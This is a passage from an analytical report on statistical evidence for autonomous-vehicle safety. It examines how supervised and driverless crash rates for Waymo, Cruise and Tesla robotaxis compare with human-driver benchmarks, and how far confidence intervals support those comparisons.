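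The supervised cars had 19 real contacts, or about 3 per million miles. Adding the 27 predicted contacts raises the rate to about 7.5 per million miles, which is Waymo's implied estimate of how often the same software would have touched something on those roads without a safety driver. If the simulations are right, safety drivers prevented more than half of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred.

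### How far to trust the predictions

The estimate depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would behave, which could raise or lower the collision count. In the wrong-way case, the simulated car braked to a stop and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour. Waymo assumed from the circumstances that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would not swerve. If it had assumed an alert driver, the simulation might not have produced a collision. In other cases, a model that makes people brake slightly too promptly would leave out collisions that should be counted. Waymo owns the models and has a commercial interest in the result. The paper describes the events and includes drawings of the most serious ones, but an outside researcher would need the models, the software and the sensor logs to repeat the simulations.

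Each model also gives a single response to a given situation, although real drivers differ and sometimes look away. Suppose that among tens of thousands of takeovers there were 270 close calls, and that one driver in ten would have reacted too late in each. A model of a typical driver would record no contact in any of them, although on average 27 would have ended in contact, as many as the simulations found in total. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest assigning probabilities to a range of responses instead. They also note that using a single response may overcount collisions, since some of the people in the simulated ones might have got out of the way.

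The simulations cover only a few seconds, partly because people's behavior is much harder to predict over a longer period. The car also recorded its sensor data along the path it really took, so the data fit the simulated path less well the further the two paths diverge. The method therefore works best when danger is immediate. If a safety driver takes over because the car has chosen the wrong lane, which would have caused trouble half a minute later, the simulation will probably show no problem.

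Waymo did not simulate second impacts either, such as a car spinning into another lane after the first collision. Schwall and colleagues consider this a small omission. In police data for similar roads, 99 percent of collisions between vehicles, and 95 percent of fatal ones, had no later impact worse than the first.

One way to check the predictions is to run the same software on the same roads without safety drivers and count the contacts. Waymo's 65,000 driverless miles were far too few for this. At the estimated rate of 7.5 contacts per million miles, the expected number was about half a contact. One occurred, which is consistent with the estimate, but zero would have been too. Measuring the driverless rate to within 20 percent would take about 96 contacts, or nearly 13 million driverless miles at the estimated rate, all on unchanged software.

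The absence of S2 and S3 events is also weak evidence. Even if every simulation was correct, 6.1 million miles without such an event show only, with 95 percent confidence, that these events happen less than about once every 2 million miles. Schwall and colleagues agree that this mileage cannot support meaningful conclusions about severe crashes, which Waymo assesses with staged tests and other simulations.

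Even so, these simulations are much better evidence about driverless operation than a count of takeovers. They start from real situations that the system got into by itself, and they separate the few takeovers that mattered from the rest. They are most convincing when they reveal a problem, as with the right turns, because a developer has little reason to invent collisions for its own cars, while a prediction of no contact calls for more caution.

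### Why 99.9 percent and 68 percent do not conflict

Schwall and colleagues found that in more than 99.9 percent of takeovers, there would have been no contact even if the driver had not intervened. The 2021 study by Song and colleagues appears to contradict this, since Chen and Shladover summarise it as finding that 68 percent of disengagements occurred in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. If both findings were true, almost all takeovers by Waymo's safety drivers would be unnecessary, while most of those by safety drivers in California would prevent a crash.

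Song and colleagues studied crashes, not averted collisions, so the summary is mistaken. They used 168 crashes reported in California from 2015 to 2019, in which the car had been driving itself until the collision or until a disengagement shortly before it. From each written report they extracted the order of events, such as "the car slows", "the operator disengages" and "another vehicle hits the car", and calculated how often one kind of event came directly after another. A disengagement appeared in 41 of the crashes. In 28 of those, or 68 percent, the next event was the collision. In the other 13, someone had time to do something else first, such as brake or change lanes, but the collision still followed.

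All 41 disengagements therefore failed to prevent a crash, and the 68 percent figure shows how little time was left when they happened. It doesn't measure how often takeovers succeed, because the sample contains only crashes and so leaves out successful takeovers.

Song and colleagues also cite two studies that started from disengagements instead of crashes. These studies found that only 0.5 to 0.8 percent of disengagements led to a crash, but the three results measure different things.

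| Result | Takeovers included | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9 percent (Schwall and colleagues) | All takeovers on Waymo's supervised miles around Phoenix in 2019 | The share after which the simulated car, left alone, would have touched nothing |
| 0.5 to 0.8 percent (studies cited by Song and colleagues) | Disengagements that companies reported in California between 2014 and 2017 | The share that led to a real crash |
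| 68 percent (Song and colleagues) | 41 disengagements that came before a reported crash in California | The share in which the crash was the very next event |

The 99.9 percent figure also depends heavily on what counts as a takeover. Schwall and colleagues counted every event that ended automated driving, a broader definition than California's, and only a tiny fraction of these events had anything to do with safety. If the 27 avoided contacts were less than 0.1 percent of all takeovers, there were more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles in California that year, which would amount to only about 460 in 6.1 million miles. If those 460 included all 27 avoided contacts, the share of takeovers that prevented a contact would rise from less than 0.1 percent to about 6 percent, with no change in the cars or the driving.

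Because unneeded takeovers make up nearly all of the total, even a small change in the safety drivers' caution would change the count far more than an improvement in the software would. If Waymo's operators had become less cautious and taken over 10 percent less often, the count would have fallen by about 2,700, while software that eliminated all 27 predicted contacts would have reduced it by only 27. The rate of predicted contacts per mile, about 4.4 per million miles in Phoenix, largely avoids this problem because takeovers that prevent nothing don't change it.

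## Supervised and driverless fleets compared in the same city

Comparing real crashes of supervised and driverless cars on the same streets can also show what the safety driver contributes. This was possible early on in San Francisco because Waymo and Cruise both ran cars there with and without safety drivers and had to report to the state. Chen and Shladover, at the University of California, Berkeley, compared both kinds of fleet with Uber's human drivers, all within the city limits and off the freeways.

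### What Chen and Shladover counted

The figures for human drivers come from Uber's 2020 report to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. Lyft's 2020 data was only 30 percent complete, and both companies heavily redacted their 2021 reports. For supervised cars, Chen and Shladover used the mileage and crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox filed with the California DMV. For driverless cars, they took mileage from the Utilities Commission and crashes from both the Commission and reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles.

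In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes (18 percent), the safety driver had switched the system off just before the impact. Chen and Shladover counted these crashes because the system had been driving until then. Leaving them out would lower the supervised rate from 15.7 to 12.9 crashes per million miles and favor companies whose safety drivers took over too late.

The last column below adds 95 percent Poisson confidence intervals. Cruise has two rows because it gave free rides under a pilot permit and paid rides under a deployment permit.

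| Fleet in San Francisco | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.2 |
| Supervised test cars, four companies | December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 | 13.3 to 18.5 |
| Driverless Waymo | September 2022 to August 2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 | 7.7 to 23.6 |
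| Driverless Cruise, pilot | March 2022 to August 2023 | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 | 38.6 to 85.2 |
| Driverless Cruise, deployment | June 2022 to August 2023 | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 | 37.2 to 102.3 |

The supervised cars crashed almost exactly as often as Uber's drivers. Using the supervised cars' crash rate to predict driverless performance would have been about right for Waymo but wrong by a factor of four for Cruise. Combining the two companies' driverless miles gives 34 crashes per million miles, which is not representative of either company's rate.

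The supervised rate has the same defect because it combines four companies at different stages of development. Song and colleagues had found that Cruise's test cars crashed more than four times as often as Waymo's in earlier years, and the combined rate cannot show whether that was still true.

Waymo's driverless crash rate is close to its supervised one, but this is weak evidence that its safety drivers made little difference. With only 14 driverless crashes, the true driverless rate could be anywhere from about half to one and a half times the supervised rate. The count also includes many contacts that a safety driver could hardly have prevented. Half the supervised crashes happened while the test car was stopped. A few extra serious errors per million miles would be hard to detect among so many minor contacts.

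### Why the rates are hard to compare

Automated vehicle companies had to report every crash, while Uber's drivers may not have reported minor ones. Two studies for Cruise of human ride-hail drivers in instrumented cars in San Francisco found 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, two to three times the rate in Uber's report. Ride-hail drivers are younger, more often male and spend more time driving than the average driver, so they are a questionable stand-in for the public.

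This difference in reporting should affect injury crashes less. Uber's drivers had about 3.7 injury crashes per million miles, and the supervised cars had 2.5. Waymo's driverless cars had none. At the Uber drivers' rate, the chance of having none over the same distance would be only about 2 percent. That is encouraging, but Chen and Shladover warn that the companies' crash descriptions often mention only injuries to people in the test car.

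Uber's figures come from the first year of the pandemic, while the driverless miles date from 2022 and 2023. The driverless cars also did more of their driving at night than Uber's drivers did, which gave them an advantage because they met fewer other road users.

The confidence intervals do not account for missing miles, and Cruise's mileage looks too low. Cruise reported a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all in San Francisco, but its two rows in the table add up to 0.73 million through August. According to Newsio (2023), Waymo and Cruise together had driven more than 4 million miles in the city since the start of that year. Because Chen and Shladover took the miles and many of the crashes from different agencies, they may have counted crashes from trips whose miles were missing. Cruise expected to reach two million miles by mid-2023. If its 44 crashes happened over that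 distance, its rate would be 22 per million miles. Most of the fourfold gap between the companies could therefore be an artifact of the mileage data.

### Insurance claims with and without a safety driver

*Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023), a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, avoids some of these reporting problems by counting liability insurance claims. In these claims, someone seeks compensation from the party responsible for damage or injury, so the count leaves out many of the crashes that other drivers cause. The human benchmark comes from over 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles of private driving, adjusted to the postal codes where Waymo drove.

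The study separated three ways of driving Waymo's cars. Carrier Management (2023) gives the mileage for each, and ProgramBusiness' *Waymo Is Using Insurance Data About Self-Driving Cars* gives the injury rate for supervised driving.

| Who was driving | Miles | Bodily injury claims per million miles | Property damage claims per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human, with the system off | 14.4 million | 45 percent below the benchmark | 2.22 (benchmark 3.34) |
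| System, with a safety driver | 35.2 million | 0.09 (benchmark 1.09) | Significantly below the benchmark |
| System, driverless | 3.9 million | 0 (benchmark 1.11) | 0.78 (benchmark 3.26) |

A claim counted as supervised if the system had been on at any time in the five seconds before impact, or if it had put the car in the situation that led to the crash. As in Chen and Shladover's study, a late takeover could not remove a crash from the supervised record. The rule also attributed to the system some crashes that the human may have caused by taking over.

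The supervised cars had about three injury claims, compared with 38 expected at the benchmark rate. The driverless cars had none, compared with about four expected. If their true rate matched the benchmark, the chance of having no claims would be only about 1 percent, so this is good evidence that the driverless cars did better than insured human drivers. Carrier Management reported a "100 percent" reduction, but the data only establish, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below 0.78 claims per million miles, or at least 30 percent under the benchmark.

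The absence of claims is even weaker evidence about the effect of removing the safety driver. If the driverless injury rate had been five times the supervised one, the fleet would still have had about an 18 percent chance of driving 3.9 million miles without a claim. A later Swiss Re study covered 25.3 million driverless miles and so gives a much firmer comparison with human drivers.

### The human, the software or the routes

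Even with enough claims, a difference between the supervised and driverless rates could have several causes. A safety driver prevents some crashes, which should make the supervised rate lower. But a developer removes the safety driver only from software it considers ready, while its supervised miles include older and experimental versions, which should make the driverless rate lower. The two effects could cancel out, leaving similar rates even if safety drivers prevented many crashes.

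When Waymo's staff drove with the system off, they had 34 percent fewer property damage claims than the benchmark, so careful drivers account for some of the fleet's good record. They also had 45 percent fewer injury claims, compared with a 92 percent reduction for the system and safety driver together. This suggests that automation helped, though the manual drives were for collecting data and may have taken place on different roads.

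Routes probably explain less of the difference in claims, because the benchmarks for supervised and driverless miles are nearly equal, at 1.09 and 1.11 injury claims per million miles. The cars evidently drove in areas where human drivers pose similar risks to insurers. However, postal codes do not distinguish freeways from side streets or midnight from rush hour. Chen and Shladover also criticized the study for combining San Francisco with Phoenix and for relying on estimates of how far insured people drive.

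A cleaner test would run the same software on the same routes at the same hours, with a safety driver on some days and without one on others. This is feasible for all reported contacts, because detecting a rise from 14 to 28 per million miles would take about 1.3 million miles in each mode, with the 95 percent confidence and 80 percent chance of success that RAND used. Detecting a doubling of the injury claim rate from 0.09 per million miles would take about 206 million miles in each mode, far more than a developer could drive on unchanged software.

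Public data does not allow a comparison of supervised and driverless operation for most of Waymo's fleet. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined federal crash reports through 2024 and found 89 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person might have called the police, 64 of them in driverless operation. Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so the other 25 crashes cannot be used to calculate a national crash rate for supervised operation. Tesla has removed the monitors from some of its robotaxis, so their records before and after the change could also be compared if mileage is available for each stage.

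### What pooling does to a conclusion

The Swiss Re study also reported 93 percent fewer injury claims over 39.1 million supervised and driverless miles combined. A safety driver was aboard for nine-tenths of those miles, so the figure mostly reflects supervised driving. Later that year, Waymo (2023) acknowledged that this problem was common when it presented a new crash study as one of the first to use only driverless miles.

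Pooling is harder to notice when a study counts crashes but not miles. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Abdel-Aty and Ding compared 548 California crashes of Level 4 vehicles with crashes of ordinary cars. They matched each Level 4 crash with five crashes of ordinary cars at the same or a similar location, controlling for the day and time, and looked for features more common in one group. They concluded that automated vehicles are generally safer than human drivers in most similar situations, but not at dawn or dusk or when turning.

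Abdel-Aty and Ding do not say how many of the 548 cars had someone at the wheel, but other data gives a rough minimum. Newsio counted 102 driverless crashes by Waymo and Cruise up to about August 2023, while Abdel-Aty and Ding collected California reports only through June. Even if all 102 were in their sample, about 450 of the cars, or four in five, would have had someone at the wheel.

The wider dataset includes 319 rear-end crashes between a Level 4 vehicle and an ordinary car. Based on Abdel-Aty and Ding's percentages, the Level 4 vehicle was in manual mode, with a person driving, in about 139 of them, or 44 percent. The share was 72 percent when the Level 4 vehicle hit the car ahead. Some of these manual-mode crashes may have followed a late takeover, but the others provide no evidence about automated driving, with or without supervision.

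The method also cannot show which vehicles crash less often, so it cannot establish Abdel-Aty and Ding's finding that automated vehicles are safer. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over a certain distance, 10 of them while turning, and automated cars have 10 over the same distance, two of them while turning. The odds that a crash involves a turn are then 2.25 times as high for the automated cars, although they have 80 percent fewer turning crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding write that direct comparisons of crash rates are not viable because the two groups drive such different distances.

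The result for dawn and dusk is especially fragile. The odds ratio is 5.25, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 10.8, but according to the supplement by Abdel-Aty and Ding, only 14 of the 548 crashes (2.55 percent) happened at dawn or dusk. The share among all the human crashes was higher, at 4.9 percent, so the increased odds appear only after matching and adjustment. Since the researchers had already matched crashes by time of day, the light may have differed enough to inform the estimate within only a few matched groups.

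Some of these findings are more likely than others to apply to driverless cars. If low sun interferes with the sensors, it will do so with or without a safety driver, and the effect could be worse without one to correct it. The same goes for difficulty with turns. The low odds of a broadside crash, 0.17 times those for human drivers, are less likely to carry over. Safety drivers had prevented or softened nearly all the angled collisions in Waymo's Phoenix study, so they may have prevented many such crashes in California too. None of the odds ratios can serve as a numerical estimate for a driverless fleet.

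### Cruise's first million driverless miles

Counting driverless miles separately from supervised ones removes the safety driver's influence, but a small driverless total can still be misleading. Cruise announced that over its first million driverless miles, its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable environment. It also claimed 92 percent fewer collisions in which its car was the main contributor, and 73 percent fewer with a meaningful risk of injury.

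Cruise listed 36 collisions, one of which caused a reported injury. In that crash, a Cruise car was turning left when another driver drove straight from a turn-only lane at over 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. Police held the other driver responsible, but Cruise still changed its software. In five of the 36 collisions, a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle touched a stationary Cruise car.

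Cruise's claimed improvement depended on the benchmark. Cruise first compared its cars with human ride-hail drivers who had at least one collision every 20,000 miles, or 50 per million. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* then presented the full research, based on 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving. Chen and Shladover report that the final estimate was one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million. The new benchmark raised the claimed reduction in collisions from 54 to 65 percent, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*.

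Both percentages imply that Cruise counted about 23 collisions, so the improvement came from the benchmark rather than the cars. Cruise left out contacts that it thought human drivers would not have reported. Counting all 36 contacts would reduce the 65 percent improvement to 45 percent. That total is more than twice the 15.5 crashes per million miles that Uber reported. Chen and Shladover suspected that the ride-hail study had counted some human crashes twice, which would have made Cruise look better.

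In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car dragged her about 20 feet and probably injured her further, as Teoh and colleagues describe. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month. Cruise also paused driverless operations nationwide (TechYes, *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human*, 2023). By December, Cruise had lost its chief executive and laid off 24 percent of its staff (Wombatech, *Human drivers crash a lot more than Waymo's software, data shows*, 2023).

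The million miles did provide useful information about more common events. The 36 collisions suggest a rate of between 25 and 50 per million miles. The single injury crash shows, with 95 percent confidence, an injury-crash rate below the 6.71 per million miles that Waymo estimates for human drivers in San Francisco, provided Cruise knew of all the injuries.

Serious pedestrian crashes are much rarer. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied had about one police-reported pedestrian crash every 12 million miles. A fleet five times as likely to hit pedestrians would have about a two-thirds chance of driving a million miles without such a crash, so Cruise's clean record could not rule out a serious weakness around pedestrians. The October crash also cannot establish how often such events would have happened, because it was a single case that another driver started.

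The dragging also exposed a failure that supervised testing would tend to hide. A safety driver who had just seen a person thrown under the car would very probably stop the car and keep it still, so the developer would not learn what the system would have done next. Cruise's first million driverless miles did not test this either, because the Cruise car was already stationary in all five collisions with people outside vehicles. A developer can test what the car does after hitting someone by using a dummy on a closed track.

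## Tesla's published mileage, with and without monitors

Cruise published its driverless miles separately, but Tesla's figures come from three kinds of driving. Both Tesla and its critics sometimes use figures from one kind as evidence about another.

| Cars | Who is aboard to step in | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' cars with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on | The owner | More than 10 billion by May 2026 |
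| Austin robotaxis with safety monitors | A Tesla employee | About 800,000 by February 2026, by an outside estimate |
| Driverless robotaxis | Nobody | About 3.1 million by October 18, 2026 |

Tesla told California in a February 2026 filing that its "robotaxi" service there uses FSD (Supervised), a Level 2 system, with a licensed driver at the wheel (DSHR's Blog, 2026). These supervised miles made up most of Tesla's early robotaxi total. DesignRush's *Waymo Widens Robotaxi Lead Against Tesla With 450K Weekly Paid Rides* gives 1 million miles in the Bay Area in late 2025, compared with 250,000 in Austin.

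### How Tesla counts its customers' collisions

Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag. It attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. Tesla says this window captures crashes in which the driver or FSD ends automated driving shortly before impact, as TechCrunch reported in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla says it publishes airbag deployments instead of injuries because its cars send deployment data automatically. In November 2025, it reported about 5 million miles per major collision and 1.5 million per minor collision with FSD.

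The "U.S. average" in Tesla's report combines government data with data from Teslas that people drive manually. Tesla divides all the miles driven in the country by the estimated number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. To get separate averages for highways and other roads, it uses the split between them in the manually driven Teslas. It also estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major ones in those Teslas.

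In May 2026, Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy challenged these comparisons in an investigation for Reuters. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised their findings the next month in a letter to NHTSA, which Markey's office (2026) published. By then Tesla's chief financial officer had reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and Musk had used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes.

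The difference in severity is a serious flaw. Many crashes leave a car needing a tow without setting off an airbag, so the national count includes milder crashes than Tesla's, which makes FSD look better. Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match among the federal databases, but the senators point out that the federal data has a separate category for airbag deployments. Tesla also compares its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features.

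Another objection is that Tesla uses a five-second window, while NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. This probably matters less, because most emergencies that FSD creates will be over within five seconds. But unlike the Swiss Re study of Waymo, Tesla makes no exception for earlier takeovers that the system made necessary. If an owner takes over to swerve away from one danger and hits something eight seconds later, Tesla presumably counts the crash as manual driving.

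According to the letter, Tesla can also miss some of the worst crashes. If an impact destroys the car's communications equipment, Tesla's automated system receives no data. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges that poor cellular coverage and damage can affect its counts.

Former Tesla employees who had labeled video from customers' cars told Reuters about FSD hitting a concrete wall, failing to avoid a construction zone and nearly striking children. Their accounts are evidence that such failures happened, but they don't show how often.

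Tesla considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid". This comparison avoids the mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by whether a car was towed, and it removes most of the difference in the age of the cars. But owners choose when to use FSD. Someone who switches it off in heavy rain, or before a junction where it has made mistakes, moves difficult miles into the manual record.

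Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD and the owner supervising it together. If every major collision came from an error that the owner missed, and owners missed one dangerous error in ten, the same software driving alone would have a major collision every 500,000 miles instead of every 5 million.

Federal crash counts don't show how safe FSD is either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in reports for July 2026. That was the most in any month, and four of the crashes were fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe further deaths in heavily redacted records. The counts combine FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system, and NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the counts alone.

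The financial newsletter Motorhead (2026) counts 950 airbag crashes with these systems from January to September 2026 in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*. The number of crashes away from highways had nearly tripled in a year. Motorhead considers this a decline in safety, but Tesla's reports show that city driving had also grown from 36 to 42 percent of FSD miles. City streets are more complex than highways, so that shift could raise the crash rate even if the software had not changed.

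### Fourteen crashes with monitors aboard

Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a monitor in each. By mid-February 2026 it had reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) notes that Electrek extrapolated a total of about 800,000 miles from Tesla's earlier figures, and that Tesla had not confirmed it.

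These figures give one crash every 57,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. With only 14 crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 29 per million, and it doesn't account for error in the mileage.

Fortune (2026) reported that the robotaxis were crashing about eight times as often as human drivers, based on a human average of one crash every 500,000 miles. That average covers police-reported crashes, whereas companies must also report minor contacts to NHTSA. Fortune had earlier listed some of Tesla's, including two that few drivers would report to the police. In one, a car reversed into a pole or tree at 1 mph, and in the other, a car backed into a fixed object at 2 mph. A third car was in a collision with a heavy truck at 4 mph.

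The result changes enormously with the benchmark. The San Francisco figures below are the ones that Chen and Shladover discuss.

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Crashes expected in 800,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes, United States | 500,000 | 1.6 |
| Tesla's estimate for minor collisions, United States | 229,000 | 3.5 |
| Electrek's estimate including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 4 |
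| Uber's drivers in San Francisco, as reported by Uber | 64,000 | 12 |
| Ride-hail drivers in Cruise's San Francisco study | 15,414 | 52 |

Depending on the benchmark, Tesla's 14 crashes could be almost nine times the number expected from human drivers or about a quarter of it. The last two rows are too lenient, because San Francisco's streets are probably harder than the parts of Austin where Tesla operated. The first row is too strict, because Tesla estimated the 229,000-mile figure, which its critics also use, partly from its own manually driven cars, and its crash detection may not register a bump at 1 mph.

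Researchers can make the comparison fairer by leaving out contacts that a human driver would not have reported. Teoh and colleagues did this for Waymo, and also discarded about a quarter of the automated vehicle reports as duplicates, off-road events or incidents that were not really crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). For most of this period, nobody outside NHTSA could do the same for Tesla because the company redacted its crash descriptions as confidential business information. Tesla also took five months to add a minor injury and hospitalization to its report on a July 2025 crash, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

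Waymo reports crashes under the same federal order, which allows a rough comparison. In autumn 2025, Electrek counted 1,267 Waymo crashes and 125 million driverless miles, or about 10 crashes per million miles. That is a little over half of Tesla's estimated rate, even though Tesla's cars had monitors aboard. Waymo's driverless rate would be lower still, because the count includes supervised crashes and probably duplicates. But the wide interval around Tesla's estimate just includes 10 per million, and the two companies drove in different places.

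Electrek called the Austin record "particularly damning" because a monitor could have intervened at any moment. If the monitors caused few of the crashes, the cars would probably crash at least as often without them. But that minimum rate counts crashes of every severity together, including bumps that a monitor beside the driver's seat could hardly have foreseen. Motorhead reported that two of the early crashes happened while Tesla staff were driving the car remotely.

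Motorhead finds 19 crashes with monitors aboard in filings through September 2026, two of which injured someone. At 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about two in the first 800,000 miles alone. The injury record therefore gives no sign that the monitored cars injured people more often than human drivers do. It also can't show how the cars would have done without monitors, because Tesla hasn't published how often its monitors prevented a crash.

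### From one driverless car to a million miles

Tesla began removing monitors on January 22, 2026, but in March Electrek reported that only one driverless car was operating at a time, in a small part of the Austin service area. The Austin service seems to have become fully driverless only in August, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that cites tracking data given to The Verge. Crashes in Austin during the first half of the year may therefore have involved cars with monitors.

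On July 22, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 miles without monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). He added that in any incidents Tesla had reported, someone else had hit a stationary robotaxi. Tesla did not define "notable". Motorhead counted six reported crashes involving Tesla's driverless cars in May and June. EVWire describes two crashes from the filing for mid-June to mid-July, and both fit Elluswamy's account. In Austin, another driver hit an empty Tesla waiting at a red light, and in Dallas, another hit one that was parked.

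Live in the Future's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Drove 380,000 Miles With Zero Incidents* applied the Poisson test to the July claim, using a human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles from a Waymo study. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.06 injury crashes over 380,000 miles and would have none about 35 percent of the time. An average human fleet could therefore easily have matched Tesla's clean record.

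Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that Tesla had reached one million driverless miles by September 3. A fleet that matched the same benchmark would have about a 6 percent chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla would have needed about 1.08 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate was below the benchmark.

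### The October report

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, released on October 22, covers 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) driven by October 18 in seven cities in Texas, Florida and California, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla reported no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Using police data, it estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

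If nine is the right expectation, the chance of no injury crashes is exp(−9), or about one in 8,000. For airbags, the chance is exp(−4), or about 2 percent. Luck is a poor explanation for that record. But the record tests the cars' own driving only if nobody was aboard to step in, and the mention of California gives reason to doubt that. In its February filing, Tesla described a driver in every car there, and Motorhead wrote in November that Tesla still could not provide paid driverless rides in the state.

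Other figures suggest that nearly all of the 3.1 million miles were driverless. Motorhead puts the driverless total at nearly 2 million miles through September. According to Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, Tesla reported 438,000 miles in Austin with no monitor aboard and 558,000 across all its markets in the week to October 18. That was its best week, so the first 18 days of October probably added a little over a million miles, bringing the driverless total close to 3.1 million.

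A total that included all the monitored miles would be much larger. Live in the Future put Tesla's robotaxi mileage in July at 2.5 million, of which only 380,000 miles were driverless. Adding the driverless miles since then would bring the total to more than 5 million by mid-October, even without any new monitored miles.

The 3.1 million miles could still include some supervised miles from California, but the result would hold even if two-thirds of the total were supervised. At Tesla's benchmark, about one million driverless miles without an injury crash are enough for 95 percent confidence.

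The claim of no injuries is harder to defend. *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, The Machine Record's summary of a federal report, describes a robotaxi that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph near a Dallas work zone in September. One of its two riders said they had sought medical care, and Tesla filed the event as a minor injury with hospitalization. Tesla may not have counted it as an injury crash, either because the complaint was unconfirmed or because the car hit a pothole.

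Reports disagree about whether there was a second driverless crash with an injury. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes an injury treated in hospital after a 5 mph crash in Austin involving a Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that both Cybercab injury crashes happened at higher speeds, during tests with a driver aboard. Motorhead also counts only one driverless crash with an injury through September.

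Tesla's result still holds after these corrections. If human drivers would average nine injury crashes over 3.1 million miles, the chance of their having at most one is about 1 in 800, and the chance of at most two is about 1 in 160. Tesla had one injury crash over that distance, so its rate is below about 1.5 per million miles with 95 percent confidence, roughly half its benchmark.

A bigger question is whether the benchmark fits Tesla's roads. When Tesla entered Miami, Houston, Tampa and Orlando, its service areas were in quieter neighborhoods outside the city centers, according to a Reuters report cited by Live in the Future. The cars also did not operate between midnight and 6 a.m., according to DoNews. If human drivers on those streets at those hours had half as many injury crashes as Tesla assumed, they would average 4.5 over the same distance and have at most one about 6 percent of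 the time, so the evidence would fall just short of 95 percent confidence.

The October figures are therefore good evidence that Tesla's driverless cars injure people less often than average drivers do, provided its service areas are not much safer than the benchmark assumes. They provide almost no evidence about deaths, because at the human rate in RAND's calculations, 3.1 million miles would result in about 0.03 deaths.

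### What the federal reports add

The crash reports that NHTSA released in November 2026 allow a rough comparison of Tesla's robotaxis before and after it removed the monitors. Motorhead counts 43 crashes since July 2025, 24 of them in driverless cars. Those 24 crashes occurred over nearly 2 million driverless miles, a rate of about 12 per million miles, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 8 to 18. The estimated rate with monitors was 17.5 per million miles.

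This difference does not show that the cars are safer without monitors. A difference this large could easily arise by chance, and the monitored mileage is only an estimate. The driverless cars also had newer software and drove in more cities, some of them in quieter areas. As with Waymo's supervised and driverless fleets, an improvement in the software could hide the effect of removing the human.

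Tesla's driverless mileage grew faster than its driverless crashes, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. Total driverless mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to one million on September 3 and nearly two million by the end of that month. That is about 24 crashes per million miles up to late July, 15 in the next six weeks and 6 in the rest of September. The dates do not line up exactly, and late reports could add to the last figure, but there is no sign that the driverless crash rate was rising.

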